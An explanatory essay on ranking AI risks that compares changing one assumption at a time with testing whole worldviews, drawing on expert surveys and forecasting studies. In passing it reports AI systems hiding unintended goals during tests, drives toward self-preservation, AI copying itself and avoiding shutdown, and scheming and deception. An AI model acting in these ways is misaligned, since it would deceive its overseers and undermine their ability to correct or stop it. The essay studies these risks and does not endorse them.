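# Changing AI risk assumptions one at a time or as whole worldviews

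## What is the difference between changing one assumption and changing a whole worldview?

AI could do great harm in more than one way, and governments, AI companies and charitable funders cannot give every danger the same attention. They rank the dangers, at least roughly, whenever they decide where money and skilled staff should go. Catastrophes of the kind they fear have not yet happened, so they have to base the ranking on beliefs about the future, such as how hard it will be to make AI do what its developers want.

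These beliefs are uncertain, so a careful analyst checks whether the ranking would stay the same if some of them were wrong. The analyst can change one belief and keep the others fixed, or change all of them together to match the outlook of someone who sees AI quite differently. The two tests may give different answers.

### Three risks and four beliefs

The risk of misalignment is catastrophe from AI pursuing goals nobody intended. The risk of misuse is catastrophe from people using AI to do harm, such as spreading a disease or shutting down a power grid. The risk of power concentration is catastrophe from a small group using AI to seize control. The Windows on Theory blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sorts bad outcomes into similar categories and notes that they overlap, because a group might well use AI for an attack while trying to gain power.

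Experts differ widely on how likely these outcomes are. Some think AI could escape human control and cause human extinction, while others find this implausible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. So the disagreement about risks is largely about inputs. An analyst would call each input a parameter, an uncertain quantity that the analysis takes as given. Four parameters matter most here.

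Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe a small experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI may speed up AI research.

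State competence is how well governments notice and respond to dangers from AI.

Misuse potential is how much AI adds to what malicious people can already do, so a recipe that anyone can find in a library does not count. In 2025 several companies put extra safeguards on new models after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Each belief bears on each risk, though not always in the same direction.

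| If this is so | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | The risk rises, because developers may release systems whose goals they failed to set. | The risk may fall, because attackers also struggle to make AI do what they want. | The risk may fall, because a small group needs AI that obeys it. |
| Takeoff is fast | The risk rises, because developers have less time to find and repair faults. | The risk rises, because defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. | The risk rises, because whoever is ahead may gain a lead that nobody can close. |
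| States are competent | The risk falls, because regulators can demand tests and stop dangerous projects. | The risk falls, because police and health agencies can prevent attacks or limit the damage. | The effect is unclear: a capable state can stop a private group, but it is also a strong instrument for a group inside it. |
| Misuse potential is high | The risk rises a little, because a misaligned system could use the same dangerous abilities. | The risk rises, almost by definition. | The risk rises, because a group can turn the same abilities on its opponents. |

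The assumption about how difficult alignment is may be hard to change on its own. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AI threatens catastrophe and that aligned AI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, since an obedient system will also obey bad people. They think developers could in principle align AI without making misuse more likely, but that many current techniques plausibly do make it more likely. If they are right, someone who changes their mind about alignment may rank a different risk highest and be no less worried overall.

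### Changing one belief at a time

One-way sensitivity analysis means changing one parameter at a time, with the others at their central values, to see whether the result changes. The analyst needs a model that turns the four parameter values into a score for each of the three risks, which may be anything from a set of equations to a scoring sheet. The analyst picks a central value for each parameter, usually a best guess, runs the model once and notes which risk ranks first. The analyst then chooses a low and a high value for each parameter, and runs the model with alignment difficulty at its low value and again at its high value, leaving the other three unchanged. Alignment difficulty then goes back to its central value before the analyst changes takeoff speed.

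Qian and Mahdi (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, work through a toy case with four inputs and the formula

Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄.

The example starts every input at 0.1, which makes Y equal to 0.12, and then raises each input by 10 percent in turn. Raising X₄ increases Y by 8.33 percent, compared with 1.75 percent for X₁ and 0.83 percent each for X₂ and X₃. X₄ has the largest effect here, but the ranking depends on the starting point. If all four inputs start at 0.8, X₁ has the largest effect, at about 6.5 percent, and X₄ comes second, at about 3.8 percent. The choice of central values is therefore itself an assumption, and an important one when experts cannot agree on what those values should be.

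Analysts usually draw the results as a tornado diagram. YHEC's *Tornado diagram* (2016), a glossary entry from a health economics consultancy in York, describes a chart in which each parameter has a horizontal bar. The bar runs from the result at one extreme value to the result at the other, on either side of the central result. The bars are ordered from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, which produces the funnel shape. For a ranking of risks, the useful result to plot is the gap between two scores, such as the misalignment score minus the misuse score. If a bar crosses zero, changing that belief alone can reverse the order of the two risks.

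Changing one input at a time is very common. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed 131 papers on valuing flexible investments and found that 66 percent used this method. It is nearly universal in health economics. *Tornado Diagrams Only Tell Us 5% of the Story* (Taylor and Davis, 2024) looked at recent appraisals for NICE, the British body that judges whether treatments are worth their cost, and found the method in all of them, mostly with a tornado diagram.

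The method is popular for good reasons. It takes little computation, because each extra parameter adds only two runs, and a reader can take in the chart at a glance. Most importantly, the analyst knows what caused any change. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) criticise the practice severely in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, but they accept that if only one input has moved, the change in the result must come from that input. They also suspect that modellers favour the method because they feel comfortable near their baseline, and because moving everything might reveal an embarrassingly wide range of results.

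### Correlated beliefs and worldview bundles

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a car seat will hold the people who sit in it. The typical occupant is 170 cm tall and weighs 70 kg. Changing one measurement at a time, the engineer tests people 170 cm tall who weigh 45 kg and 115 kg, then people weighing 70 kg who are 150 cm and 195 cm tall. The seat holds all of them. But the person most likely to break it is both very heavy and very tall, because a tall person slides the seat to the end of its rail, and the engineer hasn't tested anyone like that. That combination is realistic, since among people 195 cm tall, a weight of 115 kg is much less unusual than 70 kg.

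Height and weight are correlated. Correlation is the tendency of two quantities to be high or low together, in which case it is positive, or in opposition, in which case it is negative. The usual measure is the Pearson coefficient, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Analytic sensitivity analysis for models with correlated input variables*, write as

ρ = E[(x − μₓ)(y − μᵧ)] / (σₓσᵧ).

The formula multiplies each person's difference from the average height by their difference from the average weight. The product is positive for tall, heavy people and also for short, light people, whose differences are both negative. The formula then averages the products over everybody (the E) and divides by the standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ, which measure how widely heights and weights spread. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a value near 0 means there is little or no straight-line link. Zhu and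 colleagues note that many methods of sensitivity analysis assume inputs with no such links, although inputs in real applications often have them.

*Multichoice Modeling* (2026) describes a business case in which one-way analysis failed for a similar reason. A company wanted to lower its unit cost, so it varied its cost inputs one at a time. As it had expected, the price of concrete had the most influence. But the company could not base an investment on this result, because it could not buy a change in a single input, only upgrades that could shift several inputs together.

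Beliefs about AI may cluster. A worldview is a set of beliefs about AI that the same people tend to hold together, and a worldview bundle gives every parameter one value, chosen so that together the values express one worldview. Survey evidence is needed to show how far people's beliefs cluster in this way. The following two bundles are only examples, though they borrow from arguments that Bengio and colleagues report.

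A worried person might think alignment is hard because training gives developers only loose control over a system's goals, and a capable system can hide unintended goals during tests. They might also expect a fast takeoff, because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. They might expect governments to notice late and then argue about what to do, while AI gives a lone attacker skills that used to require a trained team.

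An unworried person might think that alignment is ordinary engineering, in which developers monitor their systems and fix the faults they find. In this view, shortages of data or energy keep progress gradual, so governments have years to learn from small accidents, and they use that time. AI also adds little to what malicious people can do, because a computer program cannot do the hard parts of an attack, such as getting the materials and escaping notice.

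The worried worldview assumes that alignment is hard, takeoff is fast, the potential for misuse is high and state competence is low. The unworried worldview assumes the opposite on all four. Other worldviews can mix these assumptions. For example, someone could believe that alignment is easy but takeoff is fast, governments are weak and the potential for misuse is high. That person would mainly worry about people misusing AI that obeys them.

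### How many combinations each test covers

Four parameters, each set to low, central or high, allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. An analyst who changes one parameter at a time tries nine of them: the central case, plus a low and a high run for each parameter. Of the other 72 combinations, 24 change two parameters, 32 change three and 16 change all four. The worried and unworried bundles are both among those 16.

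Saltelli and colleagues put the same point geometrically. With three parameters, the possible combinations fill a cube. One-way analysis moves from the centre towards the middle of each face, so it never reaches a corner. All its points lie inside a ball that just touches the faces, which fills about half the cube. The share falls to about 31 percent with four parameters and a quarter of one percent with ten.

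Leaving a combination of assumptions untested matters little if that combination is very unlikely to be true, but its likelihood depends heavily on how correlated the assumptions are. Suppose each of the four pessimistic values has a one in five chance of being right. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or one in 625, and an analyst could reasonably ignore the combination. If they are so tightly linked that one is right only when all are, the chance is one in five.

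An analyst with a spreadsheet can run all 81 combinations. This becomes impractical when every run needs a panel of experts, or when there are ten parameters and 59,049 combinations, many of which nobody believes. Testing the two example bundles takes only two runs, but the analyst no longer knows what caused the result, a drawback that Kozlova and Yeomans note for any analysis by scenario. If misuse overtakes misalignment under the unworried bundle, any of the four beliefs might be responsible, or some combination of them.

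It is unclear whether changing one belief at a time misleads people who rank the risks of AI, and whether a different risk would come first if they changed whole sets of beliefs together. Even if changing one belief at a time does mislead them, the same risk might still come first, because a worried worldview could raise their estimates of the risks from misalignment, misuse and power concentration without changing the order.

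## Do beliefs about AI risk really come in packages?

Testing whole worldviews makes sense only if people who hold one belief about AI tend to hold certain others too. The most direct test would be to survey a large group of people about alignment difficulty, takeoff speed, state competence and misuse potential, and calculate how their answers correlate. No study seems to have done exactly this. The closest research covers beliefs about whether people will be able to control advanced AI, and those beliefs are correlated to some extent.

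### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI, about 10 percent of the 1,090 Field emailed. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety.

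Field based the questions on 42 interviews in which AI researchers responded to arguments about existential risk. Field used a language model to extract their objections and turned the top nine into short statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The last three columns of the table give average ratings.

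| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare of their own that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
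| 5. Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| 6. We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 7. Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| 8. Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

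Field then drew a diagram linking any two answers whose correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25, and two clusters appeared. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who think AIs will have no goals of their own (statement 4) also tend to think that the risks are overstated (5) and that we can always turn the systems off (6). In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expect AIs to develop drives for self-preservation (7) also tend to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe (9). The clusters also differ in how soon people want AGI. Respondents who want it soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, while those who think we should never build it averaged 1.8.

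The diagram's minimum correlation of 0.25 is weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of answers have in common, here about 6 percent. With 111 respondents, a measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true one from about 0.07 to 0.42. Some links in the diagram are stronger than the minimum, but Field chose its five statements because they had the strongest correlations, so the diagram shows the most clustered part of the survey.

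Some of the clustering also follows from what the statements mean. Someone who thinks future AIs will have no drives can hardly agree that drives for self-preservation will emerge. Statements 5 and 9 are about the size of the risk, so they are closer to conclusions than to the inputs an analyst would vary. Even strong correlations between statements wouldn't show that people fall into two camps, because they could also appear if opinion varied continuously, with most people between the extremes.

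The largest differences in the table are between safety researchers and everyone else, but safety researchers made up only 9.3 percent of the sample. Their averages are all exact sevenths (1.86 is 13/7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. They were probably also unusual, since many came through the same fellowship. Field acknowledges that people who already cared about AI safety may have been more willing to answer the survey.

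The survey provides little evidence about beliefs on takeoff speed, because its timelines are preferences. Field asked when we should build AGI, with options from never to as fast as possible. Someone could expect AGI within five years and still wish that nobody would ever build it. Statement 3 is closer to a prediction, and safety researchers agreed with it more than others did, but it is about whether present methods will reach AGI at all, not how quickly AI would improve after that.

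Field also asked how well people knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. So the clusters may partly reflect what people have read.

A very different method has produced a similar divide. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, revised September 2026) analysed what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. The analysis identified 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic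 and 16 neutral.

The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions could not both be true. The models looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled a root. Of the root disagreements, 40 percent were about causal claims, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about facts and 11 percent about values, although facts made up 39 percent of the premises. Koçak and colleagues sum up the debate as design against emergence. Optimists see AI as a product whose makers can anticipate and control what it does, while pessimists see it as a process whose abilities and failures no one can fully foresee. This is close to Field's contrast between tool and agent.

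The split between root disagreements and those that depend on them is some of the better evidence that beliefs about AI are connected. The models found 19,499 disagreements about existential risk and classed 12,761 of them as roots, so about a third depended on another disagreement. For example, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the dangers are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. This is one of their root disagreements, and four others depend on it. This supports a link between beliefs about takeoff speed and beliefs about control, at least in how these two argue.

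But the study can't show how common such links are. Guests talk about whatever the host asks, and silence about governments doesn't reveal what a guest thinks of them. Calculating a correlation would require every speaker's view on the same set of questions.

### What separates worried from unworried forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month forecasting tournament on existential and catastrophic risks. The 169 participants were specialists and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. AI specialists gave a much higher chance of extinction from AI than superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other much.

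The Forecasting Research Institute reported that tournament participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also gave higher estimates, on average, for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. Part of what looks like a worldview about AI may therefore be a general expectation that things will go badly, which need not affect how a person ranks the risks.

The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group consisted of specialists found through Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the project, and the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with doing the most good. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters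 and two specialists. *Risk Analysis* published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

The two camps read, wrote and argued for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both camps forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The worried camp's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

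Rosenberg and colleagues identified four long-run expectations that helped to drive the disagreement:

- how long it will take for AI to become far more capable than humans in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will end up with goals that could cause humans to die out
- whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how adequately society will respond to dangers from advanced AI.

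This looks a lot like a package. The expectation about goals is mostly about alignment difficulty, the one about society's response includes state competence, and the one about how long AI will take combines takeoff speed with the date AI reaches human level. Misuse potential matches less well, because the question about killing everyone concerns what an AI could do by itself rather than how much it helps human attackers.

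The way the researchers chose participants may make the beliefs look more strongly correlated than they are. Suppose everyone in a population tosses a coin to decide whether to be pessimistic or optimistic on each of four questions, so the beliefs don't correlate. Each person's estimate of the risk rises with the number of pessimistic beliefs they hold, and the organisers invite only people with the very highest and very lowest estimates. Everyone they invite will be pessimistic on all four questions or optimistic on all four, so the beliefs will correlate perfectly within the group. Recruiting people with opposing views was a sensible way for Rosenberg and colleagues to study a disagreement, but we can't infer from their results how strongly the beliefs correlate among experts in general.

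The camps also needed different evidence to change their minds. The project looked for cruxes, questions with answers by about 2030 that would change people's estimates of the risk. Participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their risk estimate for each answer. For example, someone might put the risk at 25 percent and the chance of a "yes" at 20 percent. A "yes" would lower their risk estimate to 6.2 percent and a "no" would raise it to 29.7 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average to the original 25 percent. This question would be fairly informative by the project's measures.

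The worried camp's best cruxes tended to be about alignment and progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. A one-way analysis would therefore give the two camps tornado diagrams with different bars at the top. One of the best questions for bringing them together was whether METR, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Even so, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Another informative question for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds.

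Participants considered each crux separately, and the researchers did not measure how the cruxes correlate. They presume the cruxes are linked, since AI is more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI in a world where testers find AI seeking power. But the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in its summary of the project that the researchers don't know how strong the links are, so they can't say how people would react to several surprises at once.

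The institute has published the anonymised data, so other researchers could look for correlations in the forecasts, but they wouldn't learn much about experts in general. With 22 people, a measured correlation of 0.25 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. The way the project recruited them adds further uncertainty.

### Beliefs that do not follow the camps

The worried and sceptical camps agree on some important questions, which suggests that beliefs about AI don't come in tidy packages. Both thought it very likely that powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms humans at thinking tasks in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas, would arrive by 2100. The median probability was 88 percent among the worried and 90 percent among the sceptics. In the earlier tournament, specialists and superforecasters also often agreed about AI's short-run progress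 while disagreeing about extinction.

The camps disagreed far more about what would come after powerful AI. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 among the worried and 2450 among the sceptics. So most sceptics expected powerful AI this century, followed by a wait of several hundred years. This is some evidence that takeoff speed belongs in the package even though the arrival of powerful AI does not. The evidence is indirect, because the sceptics' long wait could also reflect an expectation that people will refuse to hand over control.

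The two camps' forecasts are closer over longer periods and for a wider range of harms. The researchers asked about the next thousand years and included very low wellbeing and large falls in population caused by AI, as well as extinction. The median chance of at least one such outcome was 40 percent among the worried and 30 percent among the sceptics. So someone who forecasts little risk by 2100 may still see a substantial chance of serious harm later. People within each camp also disagreed about which dangers were most likely, so it is hard to infer how someone ranks the risks from their overall level of worry.

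Field's statement about the moral status of AI is another exception. It barely correlates with the other statements, so whether someone sees AI as a tool or an agent does little to predict whether they think AIs could deserve moral concern. Field describes support as similar across professions, but academics and industry staff averaged 3.29 and 3.21, while the handful of safety researchers averaged 4.29. Responses were more consistent across professions on the statement that safety work wastes time. All three groups disagreed with it, industry staff most strongly.

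People on the same side also reach their conclusions in many ways. Koçak and colleagues grouped the arguments about existential risk by causal mechanism and found 38 mechanisms on one side and 32 on the other. The leading pessimistic story, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals with no place for humans, appeared in 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers. There were 106 pessimistic conclusions in total, so a single "worried worldview" would leave out many of the people who are worried.

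Economists' forecasts on a related topic give another reason for doubt. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what each would mean for the economy. If beliefs came in packages, economists who expected rapid progress should also have forecast much faster growth. Those who gave rapid progress an above-median chance forecast slightly faster growth than the rest, but the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

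The researchers also broke down the variation in forecasts of growth for 2030 by source. Most of it came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what growth would be at a given level of AI progress contributed 16.1 percent, and disagreement about the level of progress contributed 0.3 percent. So two economists who agree about the technology may still expect quite different growth. Karger and colleagues caution that respondents may have read the scenarios differently, in which case the 16.1 percent would include some disagreement about technology. Beliefs about growth may also be less tightly connected than beliefs about catastrophe, where the camps are more clearly defined.

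### Large panels that could measure the links

The best opportunity to measure correlations between beliefs is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. Its members answer new questions every month, so researchers can compare what the same person thinks about many topics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists.

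These experts disagree widely. In the first three surveys, on questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, 51 percent of the variation came from differences between forecasters and the rest from each forecaster's own uncertainty. On one question, the top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10 percent. But Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so if worldviews do divide the panel, profession is a poor predictor of who holds which.

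Later surveys cover topics closer to the four beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050. The next survey covered catastrophes, cybercrime, authoritarianism and government restrictions on AI. For several questions, the same people gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress.

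Experts think fast AI progress makes several dangers worse, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Their median forecast for the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. Their median forecast for reported cybercrime losses in the United States in 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. With rapid progress, they also saw a roughly one in four chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

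These links within a person's reasoning don't show that the beliefs are correlated between people. Every expert could agree that rapid progress makes cybercrime worse, yet those who expect rapid progress might be no more worried about cybercrime than anyone else, perhaps because they also have more faith in the police. Researchers would have to compare individuals' answers across questions to find such a correlation. The institute's summaries of these two surveys report medians and averages for whole groups, but no correlations between individuals' answers.

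MIT's survey of AI risk priorities has a similar limit for this purpose. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts usually give their judgements in rounds and can revise them after seeing what others said. The 272 experts assessed 24 risks from 2025 to 2030, both with current practices and with pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under current practices and ranked power centralisation among the five most severe. The summary reports averages for the panel, so it doesn't show whether experts who were especially worried about power centralisation were also especially worried about weapons.

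The risk categories would make the question hard to answer anyway. "Dangerous capabilities" had the highest average chance of catastrophe, at 21.5 percent, just ahead of weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 percent. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* notes that the top category includes harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and accidents. An expert could therefore score it highly because they think either that alignment is hard or that misuse is easy. MIT also counts $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe, a much lower threshold than extinction, so its percentages aren't comparable with those from the adversarial collaboration.

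### How well researchers have measured each belief

Alignment difficulty is the best measured of the four beliefs, though mostly through related questions. Field asked whether AIs will have their own goals, whether they will develop drives for self-preservation and whether people can turn them off. The adversarial collaboration and the podcast study both found that disagreement about goals and control is near the centre of the dispute. It would still help to ask people directly how likely developers are to fail to align advanced AI despite serious efforts.

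Researchers have plenty of data on when people expect AGI, but much less on how fast they expect takeoff to be. These are easy to confuse, but a person may expect AGI in 2030 followed by decades of gradual improvement, or AGI in 2070 followed by a sudden leap. The slow and rapid scenarios in the expert panel describe how capable AI will be by 2030, so they don't measure takeoff speed either. The closest measure is probably the long wait that a group of just 11 sceptics expected between powerful AI and AI's dominance.

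There are hardly any direct measurements of state competence. The collaboration identified society's response as a source of disagreement, but society includes companies and the public as well as governments. The expert panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That forecast is about whether a government will act, and it could act late or badly. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released them. People might also expect restrictions because they think AI will be very dangerous, so a high forecast doesn't necessarily mean confidence in governments.

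Misuse potential is in a similar position. MIT's figure for weapons and cyberattacks is the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on how many people want to attack, how good the defences are and what AI adds. The panel's cybercrime forecasts come closer to measuring misuse potential, because comparing slow with rapid progress isolates part of AI's contribution. But they cover only money lost, and someone who expects AI to produce many more scams may doubt that it could help anyone make a biological weapon.

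Of the six possible pairs, only alignment difficulty and takeoff speed have much evidence of a link, and nobody has reliably measured how strong it is. There is almost no evidence on how state competence and misuse potential relate to the other assumptions or to each other. Someone who builds a worried worldview has some reason to combine hard alignment with fast takeoff, but for now they have to guess whether the people who hold those beliefs also expect weak governments and powerful attackers.

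## Do the beliefs go together because of the world or because of the people?

Suppose a large survey confirmed that people who expect a fast takeoff usually also expect alignment to be hard. Fast takeoff and hard alignment may tend to occur together because of how AI works. Or the same people may believe in both for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as their temperament or their friends. An analyst who links the two beliefs in a model assumes that the first explanation is at least partly right.

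### Correlation between people and within one person's beliefs

A credence is the probability someone gives to a claim. Credences correlate across forecasters if the people who think a fast takeoff is likely also tend to think alignment is likely to be hard. Two claims correlate within one person's credences if learning that takeoff will be fast would raise that person's credence that alignment is hard.

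Two beliefs can easily be correlated across people even when evidence about one has no bearing on the other. Americans' views on gun control predict their views on abortion fairly well, but hardly anyone thinks a new study of gun deaths should change their mind about abortion.

The only correlation a person should use directly in a decision is the one among their own credences. A funder, for example, has to judge how likely it is that alignment is hard and takeoff is also fast. The number of people who believe both is evidence, because they may have noticed a real connection, but it can't replace the funder's own estimate.

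The law of total covariance shows how the two kinds of correlation fit together. Covariance is the top line of the Pearson formula, before dividing by the standard deviations, so it has the same sign as the correlation. If X is one belief, Y is another and W is a worldview, then

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | W)] + Cov(E[X | W], E[Y | W]).

In words, the overall covariance is the average covariance inside the worldviews plus the covariance between the worldviews' averages.

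For example, let X be 1 if alignment is hard and 0 if it is easy, and let Y be 1 if takeoff is fast and 0 if it is slow. Half of a population is worried and gives each claim a 70 percent chance. The other half is unworried and gives each claim a 30 percent chance. The average for each claim is 50 percent. Each camp is 20 points away from that average, in the same direction on both claims, so the second term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

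The first term depends on how people in each camp connect the two claims. If both camps treat the claims as independent, it is zero. If both camps instead think a fast takeoff would make hard alignment less likely, the worried camp might give a 44 percent chance that both claims are true, rather than the 49 percent that independence implies, and the unworried camp might give 4 percent rather than 9. The first term is then −0.05 and the total is −0.01. The worried camp still gives higher credences to both claims, but everyone would become less worried about alignment on learning that takeoff will be fast.

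A survey that asks for one number per question can measure only the second term. Someone who answers 70 percent to two questions might think the claims are independent, or closely linked, whether positively or negatively. The correlations Field found all measure only the second term.

The same formula can describe a single person who is unsure which worldview is right. The weights are that person's credences in the worldviews, which needn't match the share of people who hold each one. With a credence of p in the worried worldview, the second term is p(1 − p) × 0.4 × 0.4. It is 0.04 for someone who gives each worldview a 50 percent chance, about 0.014 for someone who is 90 percent sure of one, and zero for someone who is certain. So a person who has taken a side can mostly ignore the gap between the camps, but still has to work out how the claims are connected.

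### Does a fast takeoff make hard alignment more likely?

Even the direction of the link is hard to settle, as a short exchange on the forum LessWrong in September 2025 shows. The exchange was in the comments on Raemon's (2025) post *The title is reasonable*, which defended the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligent AI.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated whether alignment research could keep up with AI progress if a company spent only 5 percent of its resources on alignment. Greenblatt guessed that most of the danger would pass if AIs capable of taking over safety research, running as more than 100,000 parallel copies, could do the equivalent of 20 years' work before much more capable AI arrived. At 40 times human speed, 20 years' work takes six months. Whether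 alignment research could keep up therefore depended heavily on takeoff speed, while the amount of work needed stayed fixed.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replied that takeoff speed and alignment difficulty probably share a cause, the returns to cognitive labour, meaning how much progress a given amount of thinking produces. If the returns are low in AI capabilities research, takeoff will be slow. The returns would then probably be low in alignment research too, since both fields progress more slowly if, for example, small experiments reveal little about large systems. Alignment would need more work, so slow takeoff should go with hard alignment, and fast takeoff with easy alignment. Lifland added that this would make the outcome more predictable, because the extra time in a slow takeoff would partly offset the extra work.

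Greenblatt mostly agreed, but pointed out an exception. If intelligence has a small, simple core that researchers could find largely from first principles, takeoff could be very fast and alignment would be harder.

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a much fuller version of the simple-core argument. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks large language models (the technology behind today's chatbots) lack this core and make up for it with huge amounts of computing power and engineering. His main evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit into a fairly small genome. Yet people with that one design invented farming, science and computers, none of which evolution prepared them for. He concludes that a much more powerful learning algorithm must be possible, and that someone may find it.

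Byrnes guesses that once such an algorithm does anything impressive, researchers would need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. In AI 2027, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes also expects the new kind of AI to be far more prone to scheming and deception than language models, so the discovery that makes takeoff fast would also make alignment hard. It would make regulation harder too, because tens of thousands of groups could train such a system without a giant data centre for regulators to find. Three of the four beliefs would then share a cause: alignment difficulty, takeoff speed and state competence, at least in regulating AI.

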